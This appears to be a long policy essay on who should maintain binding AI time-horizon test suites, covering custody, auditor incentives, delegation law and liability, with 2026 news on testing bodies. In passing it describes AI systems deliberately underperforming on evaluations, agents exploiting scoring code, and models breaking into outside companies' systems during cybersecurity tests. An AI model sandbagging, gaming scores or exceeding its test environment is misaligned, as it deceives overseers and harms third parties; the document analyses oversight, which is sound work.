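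AI systems cannot yet invent the tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of its November update, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models help METR search its records for runs where an agent may have exploited the scoring code, although people check the flagged runs. A custodian could plan on models saving it similar work in maintenance, but it would still need people to invent the tasks.

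Standards bodies have the least capacity to build tasks. Their committees consist largely of volunteers with other jobs, and selling copies of a standard would be unlikely to pay for thousands of hours of human attempts. A standards body would have to buy its tasks, as MLCommons did, and would then compete for the same writers. A consortium has more capacity, but mainly because AISI is a member. Its smaller members could add most by recruiting people for timed attempts at the tasks, which require ordinary professional skills that are much more common than the ability to design tasks.

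### CAISSI's unstable year

CAISI shows what can happen to an in-house team without protection from the government of the day. In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials linked the decision to the administration's feud with Anthropic.

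His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting head (SC Media, *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). In November the center still had no permanent director.

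The center also stopped publishing its model assessments, apparently in June, and Congress began asking about this in August. Hindustan Times reported in June that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told the center to stop publishing them while the government implemented Trump's new executive order on AI. They also told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The center continued to evaluate models internally.

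Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political influence over the center's findings, while others think the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI has called on policymakers to give the center more of both.

This record is a warning about in-house custody, but it doesn't show that every government would treat its testers this way. AISI survived a change of governing party in 2024 and kept growing. CAISI also had no binding suite to maintain. If developers had needed its scores to sell their systems, they would have complained quickly about any interruption, and a court might have forced the government to resume testing. But a court could not have brought back an experienced director or restored the trust of staff who were considering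 other jobs.

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with the center, came out despite the halt on the center's own assessments. This supports a mixed arrangement, since a contractor can keep working when the agency's leadership changes, though the arrangement would offer less protection if the new leaders stopped paying the contractor.

### Protecting the next suite

Each custodian could stop renewing its suite for a different reason, so each needs different protection.

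| Custodian | What could stop renewal | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | An election, a budget cut or an order from ministers | A legal duty to renew the suite, with funding set for several years |
| Contractor | An expired contract, insolvency or a change of owner | Escrow, and a replacement contract that starts before the old one ends |
| Standards body | Committee delay or a shortage of volunteers | Authority to replace tasks without a new vote, and paid writers |
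| International consortium | A member's withdrawal, with its tasks or its access to models | A second copy of each member's tasks and a binding notice period |

A statute could set dates for a regulator to renew the suite and require it to explain publicly if it missed one. This would make it harder for ministers to let the suite go out of date unnoticed, though a legislature could still repeal the duty or refuse to fund it. Stein and colleagues recommend funding public testers through a mix of government budgets and industry fees. The US already charges medical device makers user fees under a programme that Congress renews every five years. Fees from AI developers could give a regulator similar protection from annual budget disputes, provided the law set the amounts and did not let developers bargain over them.

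The risk with a contractor is that it leaves with the only working copy. Companies that depend on a supplier's software often guard against this through escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier fails or breaks the contract. A task suite would need a larger deposit. Besides everything an agency would acquire under a purchase contract, it should include:

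- the reasons for any estimated human times;
- the software that runs the agents, with the settings used in past tests;
- the openly available reference models and their earlier scores;
- notes on tasks the contractor was planning to retire.

The contract should list the events that release the deposit. Besides insolvency, these could include a missed renewal date or the sale of the contractor to an AI developer. The agency should also test the deposit at least once a year by having someone rebuild the suite from it and run a reference model. If the score differs from the recorded one, something is missing or broken, and the contractor can still fix it.

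Escrow creates another copy that someone could steal. The parties could encrypt that copy and divide the key among five people from different organizations, so that any three could open it together. A dishonest insider could not open it alone, and the others could still open it if one or two people were absent.

Even a perfect deposit preserves only the existing tasks. A regulator could use them to keep enforcing a forty-hour limit for some time, but it would still need people to write the next suite. An agency could keep such people available by signing framework agreements, which set prices and conditions in advance, with a pool of approved specialists. Stein and colleagues suggest such agreements as a way to appoint outside auditors quickly when demand rises. Small, regular orders would be better than leaving the agreements unused, because specialists who don't do this work lose touch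 with how current agents fail.

A standards body might keep its committee out of task replacement to avoid delays like the EU's. It would still depend on whoever supplied the tasks, so it would need the same escrow and overlapping contracts as a regulator.

Each member of a consortium could deposit a copy of the tasks it wrote with one other member, and agree to keep working for a year after giving notice that it will leave. That year would give the other members time to replace its writers. Neither measure would protect members against interruptions in access to American models, like the one AISI had in September.

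The law should also cover periods when there is no valid suite. A custodian might, for example, need nine months to replace a suite that has become unusable. If systems without a valid score were unrestricted, a developer with a powerful system would have a strong incentive to release it during that time. Banning the release of unscored systems would keep harmless products off the market if the government failed to fund its testers. One workable compromise would be to keep earlier scores in force and let the regulator temporarily use a second, smaller suite, which it would have to build and pay for before the first one failed.

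## Who has an interest in the score

A well-funded custodian with an up-to-date suite could still produce scores that suit a developer or a government. Whether it has a reason to depends on who pays it, where its staff hope to work next, and what its government or members want from AI companies.

### What each custodian stands to gain

When a regulator does its own testing, its ministers may care a great deal about the result. In July 2025 the British government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in data centres and closer cooperation with AISI. If a binding AISI score later kept an OpenAI system off the market, the investment might suffer. An official who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company may also hesitate to fail that company's system. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, describes the pay that AI companies offer as "skyrocketing" in *ElizabethBarnes's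 Quick takes*.

A contractor wants more work, and the agency may be only one of its customers. Epoch AI, a research organization that builds benchmarks, has evaluated models for xAI and has also worked for Anthropic, METR and a British government department, according to its *Support us* page. An organization with a similar client list could end up measuring a company it hoped to work for again. Some contractors may instead have an interest in a high score. METR's mission is to publish evidence that helps the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and a developer that scored just above the limit could argue that METR's donors expect alarming results.

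Members of a standards committee have their own products at stake. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the 143 members of the EU's AI standards committee, JTC 21, worked for companies or consultancies. This figure overstates AI developers' influence, because many of those companies don't build advanced AI and national standards organizations cast the formal votes. But the members write the drafts, and a small change to the method could benefit the whole industry. For example, a system with a horizon of 60 hours at a 50% success rate might have a horizon of only 10 to 15 hours at 80%, so choosing the higher rate could put it well below a 40-hour limit. The public could at least see that choice in the published standard.

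A consortium member may want to protect a national champion, a home company its government hopes will succeed abroad. France's state investment bank, for example, has invested in Mistral, the country's best-known AI developer. A member might also want a foreign rival to score above the limit. Taking the middle of three scores protects against one dishonest institute, but not against two whose governments want the same result.

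### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how such interests affect test results comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for some plants. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions, and most were textile factories. A lottery placed 233 plants in a reformed scheme for two years, while the other 240 stayed under the old rules.

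The reform made four changes:

1. Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. Central payment. A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit (about $900), enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a full set of measurements usually cost.
3. Re-checks. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
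4. Accuracy pay. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

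The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported more violations at the reformed plants, so the improvement came from the new incentives and not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water and at the dirtiest plants. This estimate is less secure than the one for false reports, because it shrinks to about 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A likely explanation, according to Duflo and colleagues, is that the regulator seldom closed plants slightly over a limit or cut off their electricity, so those plants had little reason to clean up even when auditors reported them honestly.

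The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the reformed plants received all the changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not test it separately. Weaker safeguards had already failed to keep reports honest while plants hired their own auditors. The old rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports risked being struck off.

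### From factories to AI systems

The owner of a plant near a pollution limit and a developer near a horizon limit both want a low reading, so the developer, like the plant owner, should not choose or pay its tester. How much the tester is paid also matters. In Gujarat, low audit fees encouraged auditors to invent readings. An AI tester on a tight budget might honestly run every task but spend little time finding the tools and instructions that bring out a system's full ability, which would lower the score.

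Re-checks are harder to copy for AI, because a second test run exposes the sealed tasks again, whereas a second visit to a factory chimney takes little more than labour. A second run also checks only the tester, so if a system deliberately underperforms both times, two honest testers will report the same misleading score. Gujarat had a similar problem, because auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could run its filters just for the day. Unannounced re-checks made this more difficult. An AI custodian could run surprise tests on the version that customers use, with spare tasks that it could do without once they were exposed.

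Paying for accuracy requires a reliable answer to compare results with. The colleges could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet, but a second estimate of a time horizon may repeat the first one's mistakes. If two contractors earned bonuses for agreeing with each other, they might settle on the same cautious settings and both miss what a system can do. It would be safer to base bonuses on how accurately they score openly available reference models sent to them under code names.

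In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, so the regulator could drop a bad one and still have plenty. An AI agency with two or three credible suppliers couldn't do this so easily. The researchers had more than 13,000 audit readings, enough to reveal that they bunched just below the limits. If only eight AI systems a year needed a score, spotting such a pattern could take a decade.

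Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors, and that two years was too short to rule out later collusion between auditors and the people re-checking their work. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. AI testing probably needs longer assignments, since a tester has to learn how to get the best from each developer's systems.

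### Who pays for AI tests today

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how a sponsor can end up owning the test. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It can see all of these problems and the solutions to all but 50. Epoch may test any company's model on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024.

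Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's funding. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and followed instructions not to discuss the problems by email, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train its models on the material, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

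OpenAI's access doesn't prove that it misused the problems. Still, Epoch's safeguard of withholding 50 solutions would not work for a horizon limit. Withholding solutions stops a system from memorizing the right answers, but a developer that wants a low score needs only the questions to train the system to fail them.

Conflicts can also appear after a contract starts. Scale AI agreed in February 2025 to the government partnership that later produced DualChem. That June, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board. An ownership check when the government signed the agreement would have found no problem, and a later check that counted only voting shares would have missed Meta's purchase. None of this shows that Meta influenced Scale's tests.

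METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. On 14 August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced $71 million in recent commitments, which suggests that a tester can raise large sums without charging the companies it tests. AISI is among the donors, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office.

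METR's *Why donate?* also rules out gifts made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. Under an earlier policy described by Barnes, METR was open to donations from some of these employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as they provided less than half of its funding. Barnes also named another conflict of interest, which remains. Developers give METR free use of their models, some of it for general research, and could withdraw that help after a result they disliked.

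Apollo Research, another evaluation organization, takes the opposite approach to payment. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally charges clients a market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the result and removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the client. These rules are sensible for a single job, but they don't remove the wish to be hired again. In Gujarat, auditors could win future business by gaining a reputation for leniency.

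### The developer's control over access

In September 2026, six AI companies pledged at the White House to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. But evaluators still have no uniform rules and face a lopsided balance of power with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Anthropic gives the evaluator METR unusual freedom, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators get it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can ask METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer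 data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Testers also depend on the developer's employees, who may worry about helping them too much. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. They were the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

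Two of the three say OpenAI linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators or safety organizations. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He believed he was fired for warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

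OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed the researchers for raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

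OpenAI's statement does not describe the violations, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell testers, which could lower a system's score.

### Four remedies

Legislatures could respond by charging all large developers a levy that goes into a common testing fund. They could also assign testers at random, impose cooling-off periods before people can move between testers and developers, or cap the stake a developer may hold in a tester. How well these measures would work depends on the custodian.

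| Custodian | Levy | Random assignment | Cooling-off period | Ownership limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Protects its budget from ministers if the law fixes the amount | Little use with a single team | Useful, but makes recruitment harder | Relevant to staff who own shares in developers |
| Contractor | Replaces fees from developers | Works if several contractors use the same suite | Useful, but hard on small organizations | Essential |
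| Standards body | Could pay consumer groups and academics to take part | Works for laboratories, but not for the committee | Impractical for members who keep their industry jobs | Works for laboratories and task suppliers |
| Consortium | Makes it less dependent on its richest member | Works if the developer's home institute is excluded | Needs matching rules in every country | Should cover governments' stakes in developers |

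A levy on developers is the closest equivalent to central payment in Gujarat. The US board that oversees company auditors raises most of its money similarly, by charging listed companies according to their size. If only developers of restricted systems paid the levy, a regulator would gain money each time it scored a system above the limit. Basing the charge on a developer's revenue or computing power would avoid this. The law could also require developers to give the official tester free use of their models, so that access would no longer depend on their goodwill.

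Random assignment matters less when a regulator appoints the tester, because the developer already has no say in the choice. A lottery would mainly protect against favouritism by the regulator. In a consortium, it could stop a government from testing its own national champion, but few institutes are ready to take part. If only Singapore and the UK, which ran models in every joint exercise, were candidates, Singapore would always test a system built in London.

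Cooling-off periods have to cover moves in both directions. California's 12-month rule covers moves from developer to auditor. Moves the other way may be more dangerous, because the person could be lenient with a future employer or bring it knowledge of the sealed tasks, much as staff of the US audit regulator passed confidential inspection plans to KPMG. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before they work for a bank they recently supervised. A similar rule for AI testers would keep them out of some of the best-paid jobs in their field, so a custodian would probably have to pay them during the wait, or it might struggle to hire anyone.

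As Meta's purchase shows, ownership limits should count non-voting shares and apply throughout a contract. A non-profit has no shareholders, so the equivalent would be a cap on donations and free services from any developer or its major investors. Staff shareholdings are a problem for every custodian, because many experienced testers have worked at developers and may still own valuable stock. They could sell it or stay out of tests of that company, but in a small team the person staying out might be the only one able to repair a broken task.

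None of the four remedies would do much to stop a minister from pressing an in-house regulator for a convenient score. It would help more to have a second tester, paid from the levy and free to publish, repeat some of the official measurements. If eight systems are tested a year, a 20% sample like Gujarat's would cover only one or two, so the law should also require a repeat whenever a score falls close to the limit.

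## Who may lawfully decide and who is liable

A developer that cannot sell its system because of a 42-hour score would probably argue in court that the tester had no legal power to bind it. If the score was also wrong, the developer would want compensation. Others might have claims too, such as a company whose network the system broke into during the test. Courts in the United States and Europe have ruled on similar disputes over coal, scrap metal, telephone charges and breast implants, and those rulings limit what each custodian could do.

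### Private power under American law

A federal regulator would have the least legal trouble. Congress can leave decisions to an agency if the statute makes clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. A law that set a 40-hour limit and specified the success rate and the field of work would very probably meet that standard.

Private bodies face a stricter rule, which dates from *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A 1935 statute let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's soft coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners. The agreement then applied to the whole industry, and similar majorities could set minimum wages in each district. Companies paid a 15% tax on their sales but got nine-tenths of it back if they joined the scheme. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down, calling it "legislative delegation in its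 most obnoxious form" because the power went to private persons whose interests often conflicted with those of others in the same business. A standards committee would come close to this if employees of three AI companies could vote on a method that kept a fourth company's system off the market.

Congress rewrote the coal law so that private boards only proposed prices and a public commission approved, rejected or changed them. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that version in 1940 and applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet services. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their revenue into the fund. Each quarter a private non-profit company estimates the fund's expenses and the companies' total revenue, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the expenses by the revenue to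 get the percentage, which was 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022.

Six of the nine justices upheld the arrangement. The FCC appoints the private company's board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates. After publishing the percentage, the FCC has 14 days to make further changes before the percentage counts as approved. An agency can therefore give its final approval by doing nothing, provided it had a real opportunity to change the figure.

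The private company that administers the Universal Service Fund was "just doing arithmetic" and made no policy, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech (*Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of the Universal Service Fund*, 2025). Contractors who measure a time horizon have more discretion, for example over which runs to restart and which tasks to repair. An agency that could not open the sealed tasks would struggle to show that it had reviewed those choices, so it would need its own technical staff and the power to order a new run.

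The review also has to come early enough to prevent serious harm. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred the brokerage industry's private regulator from expelling a firm before a government commission had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could have put the firm out of business in the meantime. A contractor's score that kept a product off the market would raise the same problem if it took effect before the agency reviewed it.

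A score can be binding even if the agency keeps the final decision. The statute can attach the legal consequence to the score the agency adopts, so the contractor's figure is only a recommendation until the agency adopts it. Suppose the limit is 40 hours and the contractor reports 42. The agency could correct that figure if it was faulty, but once it had adopted 42 as the official score, it would have no discretion to exempt the system from the limit.

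A separate rule bars federal agencies from hiring contractors for "inherently governmental functions", which a 1998 statute defines as work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it. Procurement rules put approving federal licences in this category but allow contractors to provide inspection services under supervision. So a contractor could write, run and score the tasks, but an official would have to adopt the score and apply the limit. Congress could make an exception to the contracting rule, but the constitutional limits would still apply.

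An American agency could also adopt a horizon standard by writing a particular edition into its regulations. Accepting every future edition automatically would be riskier, because the committee could change what "forty hours" meant without any official's approval. Approved laboratories might get more freedom over results that favour the developer. For example, when a private body certifies a radio device, the FCC has 30 days to set the certification aside.

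An international consortium's decisions would have no automatic force in American law. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group asked a court to enforce limits on the pesticide methyl bromide that the members of a treaty had agreed on at later meetings. The court refused to treat those agreements as binding American law, partly because letting an international body make such law would raise constitutional doubts. An American agency would therefore have to adopt each consortium score itself.

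### Delegation in the EU

If the AI Office ran a sealed suite with its own staff, delegation would hardly be an issue, because the Office is part of the European Commission. An outside custodian would have to satisfy the Meroni doctrine, named after an Italian steelmaker. In the 1950s, the Commission's forerunner let two private-law bodies run a fund that charged steel companies a levy to subsidize imported scrap. Meroni challenged its bill and won in 1958. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria, and may not delegate wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

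Under this rule the Commission could hire a laboratory to run a fully specified test, but could not safely let it choose the success rate, because that choice can decide the outcome. Decisions about broken tasks are harder to classify. A written rule, such as dropping any task whose files are missing, would leave the laboratory little discretion, but testers can't foresee every fault.

The Court loosened the doctrine in 2014 in the short-selling case (C-270/12). A 2012 regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers profit when a share's price falls, and mass selling can worsen a panic. The United Kingdom objected that ESMA would have to make the sort of economic judgement that Meroni forbids agencies to make. The Court disagreed because the regulation specified when ESMA could act, required it to consult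 other bodies, and left its decisions open to review by the courts.

A dedicated EU testing agency could probably rely on this ruling to exercise some technical judgement. Relying on it would be riskier for a contractor or an industry association. The Court distinguished Meroni partly because ESMA was a public body created by EU law, whereas the scrap fund's managers were private.

If the test method became a harmonised standard, which can carry a legal presumption in the EU, the Court of Justice would also have the final say on what it meant. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), a builder blamed cracks in a Dublin youth centre on a supplier's stone. The dispute depended partly on a European standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private body. In 2016 the Court ruled that it could,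 because the standard had legal effects once the Commission published a reference to it, and because the Commission had initiated and supervised its development.

A developer might therefore persuade a national court to ask the Court of Justice of the European Union who counts as a "skilled worker" in a horizon standard. The court's answer would apply in every member state, but it might come a year or two after the disputed score.

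### An approval that proved worthless

When an approved product turns out to be dangerous and its maker cannot pay, the victims often sue whoever approved it. This happened after the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had audited PIP's quality system as a "notified body", a private organization that a government authorizes to check products against EU rules. PIP had chosen its own auditor, as manufacturers normally do under that system.

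Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010. By then PIP was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

The Court agreed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but found that they have no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices (European Sources Online, 2017). However, a notified body must act once it has evidence that a device may not comply (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). The Court left national courts to decide whether a patient could claim directly from the certifier, as the barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) point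 out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*.

Those courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any evidence that should have prompted it to investigate. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris held the company negligent in a case brought by other patients.

A similar rule for AI testers would make their duties depend on what they saw. A tester that ignored a known sign that a system was deliberately underperforming, such as sound reasoning followed by wrong answers, would have a weak defense if the system later caused harm. If it saw no such sign, it might owe the victims nothing, even if its score was badly wrong. A legislature that wanted a stricter duty would have to write it into the law.

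Courts are also less willing to compensate financial loss than injury. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), Britain's highest court refused to make a ship inspector's employer pay for cargo lost at sea, although the inspector had let the damaged ship sail after temporary repairs. Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to a passenger injured in it. A developer complaining about lost sales would be more like the cargo owner than the passenger. It would also have no contract with a tester that the agency had hired, so it would probably do better to ask a court to overturn the score.

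A non-profit with a few dozen employees could not cover the losses from a major cyberattack, so winning a claim against it would be of little use. A prudent non-profit might also refuse a contract that exposed it to such losses. The EU rules under which TÜV Rheinland worked required notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state took on the liability. A contract for a horizon suite would need a similar requirement, though insurers would have very little history on which to base a price.

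A standards body could also face claims, even if it never held a task. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court upheld a negligence verdict against an association whose standards had not called for an available screening test. The plaintiff had contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984. Other courts have been more reluctant to hold standard-setters liable, so liability would depend heavily on where the victim sued.

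### Suing a government

Governments are harder to sue for money. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows claims for negligence by federal employees but excludes those based on a "discretionary function", broadly a decision that involves policy judgement. Two Supreme Court cases about product approval suggest how the exclusion would apply to a testing agency.

*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) followed a fire aboard a Boeing 707 that killed most of the people on it. The victims' families and the airline argued that federal officials should not have certified the aircraft. The Court dismissed the claims because the officials had used spot checks, and how much to check was a policy decision. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of an infant who had caught polio from an oral vaccine alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without first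 receiving test data that its own rules required. The Court let this case continue because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step.

An AI regulator would therefore be safer from claims if its rules left decisions to its staff. A victim would struggle to get past the exclusion if the rules only called for "adequate" effort to bring out a system's ability, but would have a better case if the rules required six runs of every task and the staff did four. Lawmakers therefore face a conflict, because the rulings on private power encourage them to define a contractor's job precisely, but precise rules expose the government to more claims.

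The American statute also excludes claims for misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), this exclusion prevented a couple from recovering money after they relied on a careless government appraisal to buy a house. It could also bar a claim by a business that bought an AI system because of a wrong official score. A developer could still ask a federal court to set the score aside as arbitrary. If the court did so, the developer would regain access to the market but would not normally be compensated for lost sales.

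The EU can be liable for damage its institutions cause. Where an institution has wide discretion, the claimant must show a serious breach of a rule that protects individuals. After the Commission unlawfully blocked a merger by Schneider Electric, the company claimed about €1.7 billion. In 2009 the Court of Justice limited the award to some of the cost of taking part in a second review of the merger. A developer whose system was off the market for a year could likewise win its appeal but recover very little.

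Contractors do not automatically share a government's immunity. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the US Supreme Court refused immunity to a contractor that allegedly broke both the law and its federal instructions. A tester that followed lawful instructions exactly would have a much stronger defence, so the contract should record who decided each part of the set-up.

### Suing an international organization

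International organizations can have even wider immunity. Treaties usually protect them from national courts so that the host country cannot control them through lawsuits. The Chemical Weapons Convention states that the OPCW, which enforces it, is not liable if its staff breach confidentiality. If a consortium had the same clause and its staff leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would have no claim against the consortium but might have one against the person responsible.

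This protection has limits. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court allowed people living near an Indian power plant to sue the World Bank affiliate that had financed it. The Court held that international organizations covered by American immunity law have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which can face claims over commercial activity. Their suit later failed because it was mainly about conduct in India. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether people had a reasonable alternative to the courts, such as an independent appeals board. A treaty for a testing consortium should therefore create a tribunal with power to correct scores and award damages.

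The present network of safety institutes seems to have no legal personality, so a developer would have to sue the government that acted on the score or the institute that produced it. An American developer that sued Britain's AISI in an American court would face foreign state immunity.

### Who answered for the 2026 breaches

Tests can also harm companies unconnected to the system being tested or its developer. In 2026, models from several developers entered the systems of outside organizations during cybersecurity tests that involved Irregular, the commercial evaluator.

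Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July 2026. Its models had entered the systems of three organizations while working in, or interacting with, Irregular's test environment. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and accepted that both companies could have done more to prevent the breaches. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

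*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed in early August that Irregular was again the tester in its case. According to Semafor, the developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. OpenAI gave the same explanation when it disclosed that its models had reached the internet in one of Irregular's tests.

Irregular also ran the May test in which Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems. The Wall Street Journal first reported the incident, and Google confirmed it on 18 September. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had not needed to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* adds that Google had notified the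 authorities.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was unintentionally enabled and that Irregular's staff had failed to notice that a fictional company's name matched a real domain. Irregular published it after its customers had made their own statements. Neither Irregular nor its customers conceded legal liability in these statements.

The lawsuits so far concern a different breach, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test OpenAI ran itself. Hugging Face indicated it would not sue. In late September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed what appears to be the first case. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group does not claim to be a victim of the hack. The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's technology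 from accessing other people's computers without permission. The state law it relies on prohibits intentional access, so the court may have to decide whose intention counts when an AI agent breaks in. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that it failed to secure and monitor its testing, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged conduct (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found.

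If the nuisance claim succeeds, lawyers could try the same argument against a contractor that left a test environment open to the internet. A federal agency would have the discretionary-function defence, but *Berkovitz* would weaken it if the agency's own rules had required a sealed network. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

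A statute could require the agency that ordered the test to compensate victims, then recover the money from the contractor or developer if either was at fault. Victims would then not have to work out which company had misconfigured what. Who could be sued, and in which courts, would still depend on the custodian. The table assumes that a public authority always adopts the final score.

| Custodian | Who decides the legal consequence | Who certifies the score | Possible defendants | Court |
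|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The regulator, under limits set by law | The regulator | The government or, for the European Commission, the EU | US: federal courts. EU: the General Court for the Commission, national courts for a national regulator |
| Contractor | The agency that hired it | The agency, after reviewing the contractor's result | The agency over the score; the contractor for negligence | The courts above for the agency; ordinary civil courts for the contractor |
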